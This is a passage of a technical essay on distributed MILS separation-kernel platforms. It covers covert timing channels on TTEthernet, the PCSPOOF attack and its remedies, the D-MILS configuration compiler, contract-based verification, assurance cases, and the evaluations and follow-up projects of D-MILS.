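Suppose that black also receives a steady stream of best-effort frames through the same switch. In the second half of each cycle, red's slot on the link to node 2 runs from 127 to 129, with nothing scheduled right after it. The next best-effort frame can leave at 127 if red stays silent, but has to wait until 129 if red sends a header. By choosing between the two, red can send black one bit per cycle without touching crypto's frames and without any device breaking its rules. In ideal conditions, that is 5,000 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a twentieth of a second.

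The remedy is to fill every slot. When red has no data, node 1 sends a dummy frame in its place, and the switch never has any time to give away. This removes the signal only under certain conditions:

- A trusted component, such as the driver, must do the filling. If red could decide whether to send a dummy, it could signal by leaving some out.
- All frames on the flow must have the same length, because a short frame also frees some time.
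- Dummies must look the same as real frames to anyone who might see them. If wiretapping is possible, this requires encryption.
- The node must keep running, since a crash empties its slots. If red can crash the node, it can send at least that one signal.

No other traffic can ever use the reserved time. In the example, filling all three flows uses 16% of the link to node 2, or 160 megabits per second, even when the senders are idle. Traffic that comes in bursts wastes much more capacity. A sender that needs 100 megabits per second at its peak but averages 1 would have to send an average of 99 megabits per second of dummies. A switch could instead leave unused slots empty. A sender's silence would then not affect other traffic, but a wiretapper could still detect it, and the same capacity would be wasted.

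Filling the slots does not prevent signaling through rate-constrained or best-effort traffic. Frames in these two classes still queue behind each other, so subjects that must not signal to one another cannot safely send such traffic over the same link.

Regular timing can also help an attacker. Krüger, Fohler and Völp point out in *Improving Security for Time-Triggered Real-Time Systems against Timing Inference Based Attacks* that predictable systems offer fewer ways to leak data through timing, but make it easier to infer what they are doing and when.

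### Forged timing messages

This separation depends on synchronised clocks. A single timing message of the right kind can make a device treat the network as unsynchronised and stop sending scheduled frames until it has resynchronised. TTEthernet must therefore ensure that only compression masters can issue such messages, and switches discard any that come from an ordinary best-effort device. For years, engineers relied on this protection to justify connecting cheap, unvetted equipment to the same network as flight controls.

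*PCSPOOF* (Loveless, Phan and colleagues, 2023) reported the first attack to break this isolation. The rules for switches were sound, but electrical interference from a device on one of a switch's cables could make the switch send out a forged timing message. The attack does not contradict the proofs of the protocol, because they assume that switches either follow their rules or fail in permitted ways, and the interference broke that assumption.

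The team tested the attack on real TTEthernet equipment. With realistic traffic on the network, about one forged message got through every 15 seconds. One forgery could put devices out of synchronisation for up to a second, and typically caused the loss of about 20 scheduled messages in a row. A message that should have arrived every 25 milliseconds took as long as 65. Spacecraft usually carry two or three copies of the network in case one fails, but the copies did not help, because they all depend on the same synchronisation. In a simulated docking based on a planned NASA mission, the Orion capsule passed about 115 metres below its target and drifted away.

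The attack reveals none of the data in scheduled messages, but it breaks the partition guarantee, because a device with no arrow to black can control whether crypto's frames reach black on time and use that to send a signal. However, the attacker needs special circuitry in a device on the network, and malicious software in a partition would not be enough.

Loveless and colleagues suggest several remedies. Optical fibre cannot carry the interference, and surge protectors can block it, but fibre costs more and is less durable than copper. Designers can also place the compression masters on the far side of the network from untrusted devices, so that receivers ignore forged messages because they arrive from a direction no genuine message could come from. Cryptographic authentication would also work but would need new hardware. The researchers warned NASA, the European Space Agency, Airbus and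 others before publishing, and several of them began to adopt remedies. The SAE committee responsible for the standard also began work on allowing much longer timing messages, which would defeat this method of forgery.

### Proving who sent a frame

For authentication, Loveless and colleagues suggest IEEE 802.1AE, a standard for protecting Ethernet links that adds a cryptographic code to each frame. TTEthernet devices did not support the standard at the time. Only a device with the right key can compute the code, so it would stop outsiders from forging frames, but it would not show which partition inside a node had produced a frame.

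Virtual links with several receivers are harder to protect. If all the receivers share one key with the sender, any of them can forge a frame to the others. A separate code for each receiver avoids this but takes up space in every frame.

A time-triggered network can instead use a scheme called TESLA, in which the sender computes the code with a secret key and publishes the key a little later. Receivers store the frame until the key arrives, then check the code. Anyone can forge a frame once the key is public, so receivers reject frames that arrive after that time. They therefore need to know the time, and a TTEthernet network already has a shared clock. *Security in Time-Triggered Systems* (Wasicek, 2011) treats this clock as the central element for running security protocols efficiently.

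TESLA cannot safely protect the clock, because an attacker who can shift a receiver's clock can make an old key look fresh. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks, describes the same circular dependency in widely used internet and industrial time protocols. A TTEthernet network could use delayed keys for its data but would need something else for its timing messages, such as ordinary keys on each link.

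### Rate limits and gates

Aircraft makers also use a simpler network, ARINC 664 part 7, from which TTEthernet took its rate-constrained class. It has no timetable, but its switches enforce a maximum frame size and a minimum gap between frames on each virtual link. It also has no shared clock, so an attack like PCSPOOF would have no timing messages to forge.

But ARINC 664 only limits delay and does not keep it constant. If the example ran on such a network, crypto's frame could reach the switch just after red's header and the monitor's report, and wait up to 6 microseconds for them to go out. An aircraft can tolerate this variation, but black could read it as a signal.

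The newer alternative is Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN), a family of IEEE standards that adds precise timing to ordinary Ethernet. In its scheduled form, each output port of a switch has up to eight queues, each with a gate that the switch opens and closes on a repeating schedule. A gate controls a whole queue, so frames that share a queue can still delay each other. To match the separation provided by the TTEthernet timetable, designers would have to put flows in different queues or carefully control when each flow arrives.

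TSN has wide industrial support. Farkas (2025), in *TSN Standardization*, lists profiles (selections of features for a particular use) for factories, cars, mobile networks and audio-video equipment. According to IEEE's *P802.1DP* (2025), the standards board approved the latest profile, for aerospace, in September 2025, and it was published in November. IEEE developed the profile with SAE, which numbers it AS6675. GE Aerospace, which helped write it, expects it to replace custom network designs in aircraft.

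Fault-tolerant clocks came later to TSN. In a presentation to the group writing the aerospace profile, Steiner (2023), who works for the TTEthernet vendor TTTech, described AS6802 as the state of the art for avionics. IEEE has since added an amendment on fault-tolerant timing, 802.1ASed, which appears in IEEE SA's *TSN for Aerospace* (2026).

*Schedule-Based Attack Against TSN TAS with Frame Preemption* (Ikumapayi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) showed on off-the-shelf equipment that one compromised node can work out a TSN network's timetable by measuring delays to its own frames, then time low-priority frames to delay more important ones. A monitoring system that looked for unusual traffic volume did not detect the attack, because the volume was normal. The attack works only on networks configured to let urgent frames interrupt others without strictly holding back interruptible frames before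 an urgent slot.

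## From one policy to many configurations

The switches in a time-triggered network follow whatever timetable engineers load into them, and a separation kernel likewise enforces whatever table of permitted flows it is given. If the table lists a flow from red to black, even a kernel proved correct will pass red's unencrypted data to black. *Compositional architectures and certifications in certMILS* therefore treats the configuration as a separate part of the system, alongside the platform and the applications.

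When an arrow crosses a network, engineers have to configure it in several places. For the arrow from crypto to black, node 1 needs an entry in its kernel's table to let the network software read crypto's port, one in the network software for the label to attach, and one in the adapter for the time slot. The switch needs an entry for the frame's route and acceptance window, and node 2 needs three more to bring the message to black. All seven entries have to describe the same arrow, and a real system may have dozens of arrows.

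Configuring by hand is slow and error-prone. The Munich research institute fortiss built a small smart-grid system on D-MILS technology, and D-MILS's *D7.1 Industrial Evaluation* (2015) reports that the first set-up and configuration of the platform took more than a person-month. After one manual configuration, small messages arrived but large ones did not, because the switch was dropping packets that came faster than its settings allowed.

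The project's remedy was a *configuration compiler*. The designer writes the policy once, in a machine-readable language, and the compiler works out consistent settings for every device. D-MILS's *D5.2 Configuration Compiler* (2014) describes the prototype.

### The model

MILS-AADL is the project's dialect of AADL, a standard language for describing the architecture of embedded systems. A designer lists the components, gives each one input and output ports, and connects the ports. The smart-grid model has four main components. Two are "prosumers", sites that both produce and consume electricity. A component called SmartGrid sends them prices and can tell them to run on their own power if the main grid becomes unstable. Through the fourth, AdminArea, an administrator with the right password can request stored data. The line

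`port AdminArea.sendRequest -> SmartGrid.inCredentials;`

is one arrow of the policy. No line connects AdminArea to a prosumer, so the policy forbids that flow.

The designer can also describe a component's behavior as a set of states and the events that move it between them. AdminArea, for example, stays idle until a request arrives, then waits for SmartGrid's answer. Slides from fortiss (2015) list extra data types for keys, encrypted data and signed data, so a model can record that crypto's output is encrypted.

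A first translator turns the model into BIP, a modelling language from Grenoble with its own analysis tools. It keeps the same components and connections, along with most of the behaviour. A second translator turns the BIP version into clauses in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states conditions and the computer searches for values that meet them. This step throws the behaviour away and keeps only components, ports, connections and the designer's annotations. One of the examples in D5.2 is the familiar encryption device, in which the arrow from red to crypto becomes

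`flow(f2, pr(red,out_data), pr(crypto,in_data), [])`.

The compiler therefore works without any record of what the bypass is supposed to filter.

The compiler can derive noninterference assertions from these clauses. For each component, it lists the others that have no route to it and therefore must not influence it. The list for red contains all three other components, while the list for black is empty because all three have a route to it. A second list covers individual flows, but showing that crypto encrypts and the bypass filters requires evidence about those two components.

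### Placing components on nodes

The compiler also needs a description of the hardware, including each node's memory and processors, and the cables between nodes and switches. Engineers can write this description by hand or take it from a tool that comes with LynxSecure, the commercial separation kernel that D-MILS used.

The compiler then searches for a node for each component. Let $x_i$ be the node that it chooses for component $i$. Suppose that the component needs an amount $r_i$ of memory for itself and an amount $u_i$ that it can share with others, and that node $j$ has $c_j$ in total. The placement must satisfy

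$$\sum_{i:\,x_i=j} r_i \;+\; \max_{i:\,x_i=j} u_i \;\le\; c_j \quad \text{for every node } j.$$

The same condition applies to processors. A small example from D5.2 has three components and two nodes, with nothing shared:

| | Memory | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 needs | 6 | 3 |
| Component 2 needs | 5 | 2 |
| Component 3 needs | 7 | 2 |
| Node 1 has | 15 | 8 |
| Node 2 has | 15 | 2 |

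The three components together need 18 units of memory, so they do not fit on one node. Node 2 has too few processors for component 1 and can hold only one of the other two at a time. That leaves two placements, with either component 2 or component 3 on node 2 and the rest on node 1. If the designer also requires components 2 and 3 to stay together, no placement works, and the compiler reports failure.

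Designers can add conditions that certain components share a node, that they run on different nodes, or that a component stays within a given set of nodes. For the smart grid, fortiss required AdminArea to be on a different node from each prosumer. With three nodes available, the compiler put both prosumers and SmartGrid on node 1 and AdminArea on node 3, and left node 2 empty. The engineers' summary of this output mistakenly places AdminArea on node 2, which illustrates the risk of copying such settings by hand. Of the ten flows between the four components, only AdminArea's request and SmartGrid's reply cross the network, and the compiler listed both on nodes 1 and 3.

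The result meets the condition, but a security engineer would probably choose a different placement. Suppose an intruder takes over AdminArea and breaks the kernel on node 3. The prosumers' data is on another machine, as fortiss wanted, but the intruder can still send anything over the permitted channel to SmartGrid, which runs on the same node as the prosumers. If SmartGrid's software has a flaw, only node 1's kernel then protects both prosumers. Requiring SmartGrid to run on a different node from the prosumers would have made use of node 2, which is otherwise unused. The compiler can rank placements by a measure, but the user has to come up with it.

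Once it has a placement, the compiler looks for a schedule for each node's processor. If it finds none, it tries another placement, with an added condition to keep the next one from failing for exactly the same reason. Tools from TTTech then route the flows between nodes and build the network's timetable.

### The neutral format and the adapters

Placement, schedules and flows go into a file in a vendor-neutral format, the *MILS Configuration Normal Form*. An *adapter* for each product translates the relevant parts into that product's configuration language. In D-MILS, the adapters produced configurations for LynxSecure and TTEthernet, and a list of the flows between nodes for the MNS. Vendors treat some of these languages as confidential, so the adapters also keep proprietary details out of the open part of the compiler. The developers hoped that the neutral format would become an industry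 standard, so that customers could combine kernels and networks from different companies.

This was the least finished part. In November 2014 the adapter module contained only placeholders that returned their input unchanged, and when fortiss evaluated the compiler in 2015, the step that writes the final files was still incomplete.

The compiler is ordinary software that runs on a free version of Prolog. D-MILS planned to check the compiler's results rather than try to make the compiler highly trustworthy. A placement may be hard to find, but checking that it meets the stated conditions is easy, and bugs in the search don't affect that check. For the final configuration files, the project devised a check that, according to D-MILS's *Project Reports*, reconstructs a MILS-AADL model from the files and compares it with the original model. Because this check reads all the files together, it could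 catch the error in which two nodes assign the number 7 to different channels.

However, the check covers only the files. The vendors' tools then convert the files to binary, the devices load the result at start-up, and the kernels and switches interpret it while running. A complete argument would have to cover these steps too, but D5.2 puts them outside the project's scope, partly because the vendors' code was proprietary.

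### Contracts and the Starlight example

Correct settings produce the connections in the designer's diagram, but they don't establish that those connections and the trusted components together make a secure system. D-MILS approached that question through *contracts*. A contract consists of an assumption, which is what a component requires of its surroundings, and a guarantee, which is what the component does as long as the assumption holds.

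The project's standard example was Starlight, a system that lets one user work with a high-security component H and a low-security component L. A dispatcher forwards the user's commands to H or L, whichever the user last selected. L must never receive a high-security command, because L can send data to the outside world.

Tonetta (2015), in *Contract-Based Verification of MILS-AADL Models*, gives the contract for the whole system. It assumes that the user switches to high before entering anything secret:

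$$\text{always}\ \big(\text{high}(\mathit{cmd}) \Rightarrow (\text{not } \mathit{switch\_to\_low}\ \text{ since }\ \mathit{switch\_to\_high})\big).$$

Here "$p$ since $q$" means that $q$ happened at some point and $p$ has been true from then on. The guarantee is that L never sends high-security data out:

$$\text{never}\ \text{high}(\mathit{out}_L).$$

To prove such a guarantee, the method combines the contracts of the parts. Write $B \models P_B$ for "component $B$ satisfies property $P_B$", and let $\gamma$ describe how the diagram connects two components. Then

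$$B \models P_B, \quad C \models P_C \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma(P_B, P_C) \models P \quad \text{together give} \quad \gamma(B, C) \models P.$$

The argument for Starlight goes roughly as follows. It assumes that every secret command arrives while the dispatcher is set to high. Rueß and Tonetta give the dispatcher a contract guaranteeing that, under this assumption, no secret command goes to L. If L's contract also guarantees that it never outputs secrets unless it has received some, then no secrets leave through L. Without access to the components' code, a tool can check that these guarantees imply the conclusion. The suppliers of the dispatcher and L must show that their components meet the guarantees.

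The argument also depends on L having no other source of secrets. H has many secrets, but the diagram has no arrow from H to L. If the two shared a processor and the kernel let H signal to L through the cache, L could receive secrets through a channel not included in any contract, and the tool would still report success. The proof also doesn't cover a user who forgets to flip the switch or who wants to leak secrets.

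Tonetta also requires that no single failure cause a leak. To test this, the designer describes how each component can fail, and a tool finds which combinations of failures would break the guarantee.

### What the tools checked and what they assumed

The verification tools worked on the model, mostly behind a common interface called COMPASS, which the European Space Agency had funded in earlier projects. They left some important properties to other evidence:

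| Property | Basis in D-MILS |
|---|---|
| The parts' contracts imply the system's contract | Checked by OCRA, a contract tool |
| Rules about the order of events, some with time limits | Checked by nuXmv, a model checker |
| The system never gets stuck | Checked by tools for BIP |
| No flow from high to low, even through other components | Checked by secureBIP |
| Which combinations of failures break a requirement | Worked out by xSAP, a fault-analysis tool |
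| Information takes only the permitted routes | Left to the structure of the model |
| The kernels and network add no other routes | Assumed of the platform |
| Each component's code keeps its contract | Left to the supplier |

secureBIP checks *transitive* noninterference, which suits a system in which secrets must never flow to a lower level by any route. The encryption device needs intransitive noninterference, and D-MILS relied on the structure of the diagram for that.

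Designers can meet the platform's obligations mostly by buying good products, and the evidence for those products carries over from one system to the next. They still have to verify their own model for each new system.

### Joining the two halves

D-MILS wrote its assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation to show a certifier that all this evidence supports the main claim. In this notation, a diagram divides the main claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence such as a test report or a proof.

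The project supplied twelve *patterns*, which are ready-made pieces of argument with blanks to fill in. One is for arguing that the system has its required properties, with a branch for each one. The Composition pattern supports each property with results from the verification tools. Another is for arguing that the configuration files match the model and its constraints, and the platform and TTEthernet patterns cover the products. A tool from the University of York fills in many of the blanks from the MILS-AADL model and can refill them when the model changes.

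The patterns connect the model to the platform through the proof's assumptions. The Composition pattern has a blank for the platform properties that a proof assumes, and those properties become claims to be supported in the platform pattern. In Starlight, "L receives nothing from H" would be an assumption in the Composition pattern and a claim in the platform pattern. The platform pattern supports that claim by citing the file that lists the permitted flows between nodes, and evidence that the network enforces that list. If the designer moves L to another node, the proof stays the same, but the platform part of the argument has to cover a different set of devices.

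This arrangement makes gaps easy to see, and fortiss found several in its D-MILS evaluation. The twelve patterns support 41 of their 61 claims with evidence or further argument and leave the other 20 for the user to support. The pattern for trusted software consists of a single unsupported claim, that the component does what its specification requires. fortiss objected that the patterns ignored whether application code respects the architecture. That matters a great deal for crypto or the dispatcher, but little for untrusted code such as red's, because the platform is supposed to contain it.

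The patterns also state one assumption, that the list of required properties is complete and correct with respect to the system's threats, vulnerabilities and hazards. fortiss thought this assumption needed its own argument. An omission would not show up elsewhere in the assurance case, since every branch starts from a property already on the list.

### What the project left out

D-MILS took its requirements for configuration from a longer list, which MILS developers had drawn up for delivering, configuring and starting such systems. D5.2 is candid about what the project dropped:

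- It did not require *trusted delivery*, which would show that the software and settings that reach a node are the ones that the developers sent.
- It did not require protection against unauthorised changes to a configuration. The compiler only had to keep configurations well formed, and did not have to put the "integrity seals" of the original list on its files.
- It did not require strict proof that the whole system starts in a secure state. It still asked for a secure start-up and a check of code and data, but it left the start-up of the kernel and network to the commercial products. For the step from the settings to the intended state, it asked only for "best effort".

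The project also dropped vulnerability assessment and the rules about who may set which parts of a configuration. These were reasonable choices for a three-year research project. According to D-MILS, nobody had yet produced a design that met the full list, and some users might well need the missing parts.

The gaps are tolerable against random faults, because these seldom produce a configuration that is well formed and consistent across every device but wrong. If a disk error damages node 2's table, for example, the file will probably fail to load, or its channels will stop matching node 1's and somebody will notice in testing.

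An attacker could exploit this by breaking into the workstation where the compiler runs and, after the designers have verified their model, adding one flow from red to black to the Prolog clauses. The compiler would then write matching entries for the kernels, the network software, the adapters and the switch, and all of them would load without errors. Every kernel would still enforce its policy correctly, and the proofs about the kernel would remain true, but the policy would now permit the attacker's flow. When engineers wrote the settings by hand, an attacker had to alter several files in different languages and keep them consistent, whereas the compiler generates consistent settings from a single change.

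Comparing the files with the original model would expose the extra flow, as long as it is done on a different machine with an authentic copy of the model. If the attacker has altered the model itself, the designers could still find the change by rerunning the verification tools or by looking at the diagram, where a fifth arrow among four boxes is easy to see. An extra arrow would be much easier to overlook in a model with hundreds of components.

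None of this helps if the change comes later, while the files are on their way to the nodes or stored on a disk. The usual protection is a digital signature, which each device checks before it loads a file. The start-up code, which runs before the kernel, has to make that check. An attacker who can replace the start-up code can skip the check and load a modified kernel without changing the configuration.

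The fault analysis has a similar limit. Knowing that no single failure causes a leak is reassuring if failures are rare and independent, because two at once are then very unlikely. But an attacker who can make one component fail may be able to use the same method on another of the same make.

Later work addressed part of this problem. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, certMILS described a certifiable MILS design for secure boot and update, which would protect the software and settings of a single machine. A network needs more, because a valid signature does not show that a file is current. An attacker could give node 2 last year's validly signed configuration, in which the number 7 still belonged to black, while node 1 had the new one, in which 7 leads to the bypass. Each node's signature check would succeed. To prevent this, the signature must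 cover the whole set of configurations and its version number, and the nodes must confirm that they have all loaded the same set before any of them starts to send.

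## What the D-MILS demonstrators and later projects showed

By the end of D-MILS, the kernel and the network ran together on real hardware, but the compiler could not yet produce the files to configure them. The Open Group (2013), the standards consortium that coordinated the project, announced a budget of more than €3.8 million. LynuxWorks supplied the separation kernel and TTTech supplied the network. Researchers in Trento, Aachen, York, Grenoble and Rennes worked mainly on the tools. Two more partners tried out the results on their own systems: fortiss, with its smart grid, and Frequentis, an Austrian maker of communication systems for air-traffic control. D-MILS released its final reports in December 2015.

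### The smart microgrid

A microgrid is a small electricity network that can disconnect from the main grid and run on its own power ("island mode"). Bytschkow, Quilbeuf and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed MILS architectural approach for secure smart grids*, argue that a grid in which households also produce electricity must be at least as dependable and secure as today's one-way grids. fortiss had already built a microgrid in its laboratory with Siemens over six years, without planning for dependability or privacy.

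For D-MILS, the engineers modelled this grid in fortiss's design tool, which generated the application code and an outline of the MILS-AADL model. Each subject ran a complete operating system, such as Ubuntu Linux, in its own partition. The subjects exchanged messages through virtual network cards, and a TTEthernet switch connected the nodes.

Running Linux in every partition saved work because existing software needed no changes, but it weakened the security argument for the trusted components. SmartGrid, for example, checks the administrator's password before it releases stored data, so the millions of lines of Linux beneath it are part of the trusted computing base for that check. The separation kernel can stop a flaw in Linux from spreading to other partitions, but it can't stop the flaw from letting someone bypass the password check.

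The platform was fast enough for the grid, which had 20 milliseconds to switch to island mode. A message took less than 1 millisecond to travel there and back. fortiss had planned to compare D-MILS with a similar platform, but reports only that the round trip took less than 1 millisecond on both, so it is unclear how much the separation slows messages. The engineers also acknowledge that their grid put little strain on the network's real-time features. The measurement is too coarse to reveal covert signals such as those from red to black, which used delays of 12 microseconds, about an eightieth of a millisecond.

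The evidence for the configuration compiler is weaker, although fortiss considered it the most important part for industrial use. Running on a laptop, the compiler found a placement for the grid's four components with no noticeable delay. But its last two steps were unfinished, so the microgrid presumably ran on settings the engineers wrote by hand.

fortiss estimates that automatic configuration saves two to three days. Most of this seems to be training time. An engineer needs almost two days to learn TTTech's tool and another day for LynxSecure's, compared with two or three hours for MILS-AADL. Once trained, the engineer can do most of the individual steps by hand in minutes or hours. The estimated saving is also small next to the person-month that fortiss spent on its first set-up. Some of that month presumably went on work that the compiler would not remove, such as preparing disks and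 installing operating systems.

The assurance tools saved more time. Building part of the assurance case with them took about a twelfth of the time it took by hand. When the engineers made a small change to one component, updating the case took about half as long as by hand. The tool can detect that a part of the model has changed, but not whether the argument still holds. The engineers had to work out which proofs the change affected and rerun them.

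### What it means to meet a requirement

fortiss had also drawn up 51 requirements for a secure microgrid, and judged how well D-MILS met each of them:

| Verdict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 34 | A prosumer cannot access another prosumer's data |
| Largely met | 8 | The grid switches to island mode within 20 milliseconds |
| Partially met | 4 | Commands to devices never get lost |
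| Not met | 5 | New devices can join while the system is running |

Four of the five failures occurred because MILS-AADL cannot describe a system that changes while it runs. These requirements involve new devices, components that subscribe to new kinds of message, and users who add their own rules. The fifth requirement is for a login screen, which the language also cannot describe.

Most of the 34 successes show only that the model meets the requirement. For example, fortiss argues that one prosumer cannot access another's data because the model has no connection between them. This shows that the policy forbids the flow, but the kernel and the switch still have to enforce it. Three other requirements call for that enforcement, and fortiss counts them as fully met, citing its analysis of password checks. The citation is probably a mistaken cross-reference, but it leaves the three verdicts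 without relevant evidence.

The most detailed proof concerns a battery that must never hold more than its capacity. Before each charge, a controller checks that the battery has room for it. The rule can be written as a one-line formula, which a model checker confirmed for the battery and controller together. fortiss then proved the rule again from separate contracts for the two components. The contracts required the controller not to change the charging rate between giving a command and the battery carrying it out, and the battery's charge not to change between commands. They were considerably more complex than the original formula, but a customer could replace the battery with another make that meets the same contract, and the proof would still hold.

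*Security policies for distributed systems* (2013), a theoretical paper that grew out of D-MILS, shows how to split up the job of checking information flow. Each restricted arrow in the policy has a filter, which might let a prosumer send out its total consumption but no readings from individual devices. The paper proves that the whole system complies with the policy if every sender obeys its own filters, so a tool can check the senders one at a time. The researchers did this for a microgrid with a model checker, although they had to write the conditions by hand.

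### One house, but not the whole grid

fortiss concluded that the D-MILS platform suited a single prosumer but not the grid as a whole. Part of the problem was cabling. A microgrid typically covers a few blocks of houses, and each house would need its own cable to a TTEthernet switch. The engineers considered this technically possible but unrealistic.

The static configuration was another obstacle. According to the D-MILS evaluation, connecting one more house could require reprogramming every switch and network card, and the whole grid would then have to stop until every house had installed the new settings.

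How much has to change depends on the timetable. In the timetable for the encryption device, the link to node 2 carries no scheduled frames between 33 and 115 microseconds, so engineers could fit a new flow into that gap without moving existing slots. Only the devices on the new flow's route would need new entries. But if the gaps are too short, or the new flow has a tight deadline, existing slots have to move. Every device that handles a moved frame must then change its timetable at the same moment. If node 1 changes before the switch, its frames arrive outside their acceptance windows and the switch discards them.

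Inside one house, the cables are short and the set of computers rarely changes. A prosumer has three points of contact with the outside: its sensors and controls, the grid, and the household's Wi-Fi. An intruder on the Wi-Fi could reach only the components that the policy connects to it. Urgent messages, such as an order to switch to island mode, would arrive on time.

This result is useful, but it leaves out most of the policy that fortiss had modelled, which governs what may pass between the prosumers, SmartGrid and the administrator. In a real neighbourhood, these would be in different buildings. If the D-MILS platform covers only what is inside each house, something else must protect the messages between buildings, most likely encryption.

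fortiss thought that the technology, as it stood, was suitable only for highly dependable control systems like those in aircraft and other vehicles. Aircraft makers can fix the set of computers during design and take the aircraft out of service to change it. A training cluster has neither advantage, because nodes fail while the others are working.

### A shared console for air-traffic control

Frequentis applied D-MILS to the voice and data services that air-traffic controllers use. A controller works at one desk but needs information from several sources that should not affect one another. In *A D-MILS console subsystem for advanced ATM communication services*, Kampichler and Eier (2014) propose a console that lets several partitions share a screen, keyboard, mouse, microphone and speaker.

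The console is software in a partition, and it has to be trusted. If it sent a controller's speech to the wrong partition, or let one partition read what another was displaying, it would create a flow that the policy forbids, even though the kernel had worked correctly. Kampichler and Eier also want the console to preserve the integrity of voice and data from one end of the connection to the other. Their design keeps important information in several places and prevents a fault in one from spreading to the others, so the service can continue.

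Their paper presents a concept and discusses technical challenges but gives no test results. CORDIS lists a separate industrial evaluation of the voice service among the project's reports. All the measurements discussed here come from the microgrid.

### No attempt to break in

fortiss assessed how expressive, fast, mature and easy to use the technology was. None of these measures involved an attack, even though the microgrid offered an obvious experiment. The compiler had placed both prosumers on node 1. The engineers could have put malicious software in one and tried to signal to the other through the processor's cache.

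*Timing Covert Channel Analysis of the VxWorks MILS Embedded Hypervisor* (2021) reports a test of this kind on a different commercial product, made by Wind River. The researchers worked with a laboratory licensed to evaluate products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security certification. They showed that a malicious program in one partition could leak information through timing alone. They recommend their method for checking whether a particular configuration is vulnerable, which suggests that choosing settings carefully can help.

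The result shows that products called MILS kernels, even those prepared for certification, still need to be tested for covert channels. It does not show that LynxSecure had the same weakness. A distributed platform also has network drivers, adapters and switches to test. The closest thing to such a test of D-MILS's network is probably the PCSPOOF attack on TTEthernet, which came eight years after the project ended.

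The evaluation was also small, testing the compiler on only three nodes. At that size, engineers can check a configuration by reading it, and a search for placements finishes at once. The results provide little evidence of how well the compiler would work with hundreds of nodes, where both the timetable and the placement are much harder to find.

### Policies that change while the system runs

The first follow-up fortiss recommended was to let components and policies change at run time. Demand for this extended beyond smart grids. According to CORDIS's description of certMILS, many control systems suffer from the motto "never change a running system" because retesting and recertifying them takes so much work.

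D-MILS had good reasons to stick to static systems, since engineers only have to verify one diagram if the policy is fixed. If the policy can change, making sure that each version is safe on its own is not enough. Suppose today's policy lets red send debugging data to a recorder, and tomorrow's removes that connection but lets the recorder send reports to black. Neither diagram has a route from red to black that avoids crypto and the bypass, so both would pass every check. But tomorrow the recorder will still have red's unencrypted data in its memory and can send it to black.

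To prevent this, designers can check whole sequences of policies, assuming that a receiver still has everything that came through an earlier arrow. Alternatively, a trusted program can clear the recorder's memory before the policy changes. The Distributed Secure System did this whenever a computer moved between Secret and Top Secret work, but clearing the memory is awkward if the recorder has to keep working through the change.

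The changeover is also risky, because the channel numbers on two nodes may briefly differ if they load their new tables at slightly different moments. Time-Sensitive Networking can help with the timetable, because its switches can store a new gate schedule and start using it at an agreed time on the shared clock. The kernels and drivers would need a similar mechanism for their own tables. They would also have to discard any messages still in transit under the old numbering.

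An adaptive system also needs a component that can change the policy. An attacker who takes over that component can add a permitted communication channel at any time, instead of having to alter the configuration before start-up.

Designers can limit the damage by allowing only configurations that they have verified beforehand. This works for small systems, but the number of configurations grows quickly. Suppose that a system must keep working after losing any one or two of its $n$ nodes, and that each case needs its own configuration. The total is

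$$1 + n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

For three nodes, this comes to 7 configurations, and for a hundred, 5,051. Engineers could reduce the number by treating identical nodes as interchangeable, but the system would then have to work out at run time which node takes which role, and that calculation would also need verifying.

### CITADEL and DREAMS

CITADEL, another EU project, tried to make MILS systems adaptable without giving up their assurance. TU Eindhoven describes it as building on D-MILS and EURO-MILS, an earlier project on certification. It ran from June 2016 to October 2019, according to FBK, a research institute in Trento that also worked on D-MILS.

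The project wanted critical infrastructure to adapt safely to unexpected events and threats. According to CORDIS, frequent change also makes an attacker's work harder. An intruder who has spent weeks studying a configuration may find that it no longer exists. This reverses D-MILS's view of change, since a fixed configuration is easier to verify but also easier for attackers to study.

The difficulty is keeping the evidence up to date as the system changes. DeLong and Rudina insist that each new ability of a MILS platform needs matching advances in theory, modelling, verification and tools. CITADEL therefore designed new modelling languages and a "tool bus" to support the assurance case, according to a summary published during the project by Cyberwatching.eu, a website on European cybersecurity research. The summary predicted substantial savings over reconfiguring systems by hand, partly because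 systems would no longer have to stop during an attack or a network change.

CITADEL planned three industrial demonstrations. DeLong and Rudina's white paper, published in March by the Industrial Internet Consortium (2021), includes a case study on communications for remote airport towers, where controllers direct traffic at an airport from somewhere else. CORDIS reports that by the end of the project, the partners had deployed and validated the technology in critical-infrastructure applications and released the modelling and verification tools as open source. They expected the first results to appear in commercial products in the first half of 2020.

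These results show that distributed MILS systems can change while they run. But they come from the project's own summary, and demonstrations are weaker evidence than an independent evaluation. An evaluator would want an adaptive system tested against attacks on the component that issues changes and attacks timed for a changeover.

DREAMS, an EU project that ran from 2013 to 2017, worked on a related problem inside the nodes. The cores of a modern processor share memory and communicate over a small network on the chip, so programs on different cores can delay one another even if the network between the machines follows a perfect timetable. DREAMS developed an architecture that covers both kinds of network, so that critical and less critical software can run together on networked multicore chips. Its demonstrators came from aviation, wind power and healthcare. The project focused mainly on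 safety, which requires only that a faulty program cannot delay a critical one for too long, and this is much less demanding than preventing covert signals.

### Certification and use

As of 2026, no distributed MILS platform appears to have obtained a security certificate that covers the kernels, the network and the configuration tools together. FBK describes CITADEL's aim as laying the technical foundations for a certification framework, which is a much earlier stage than certification. EURO-MILS aimed to put a MILS system through a complete Common Criteria evaluation at the highest assurance levels, which CORDIS calls a first for Europe. A similar evaluation of a distributed platform would have to cover every device that can break the guarantee and how the devices' configurations fit together.

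No commercial product seems to combine all these parts in the way D-MILS proposed, either. Some results may have been used in individual kernels or switches, as CITADEL's partners intended, but this would not give customers a guarantee that spans several machines. Without the standard configuration format and the market in certified parts that the project hoped for, customers have to do much of the integration themselves and assemble the evidence for it.

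Time-triggered networks have done better on their own, particularly in spacecraft. TELETEL's *SpaceWire Network Management Service Suite Definition and Validation* (2023), a contractor's report for the European Space Agency, notes that besides Orion, engineers had chosen TTEthernet for the Ariane 6 rocket and for European contributions to the planned Lunar Gateway space station. TTEthernet suits these projects well because they need a predictable network and their engineers know long beforehand which devices will be on it. Still, TELETEL writes that the effort of planning, configuring and verifying such networks "turned out to be high".

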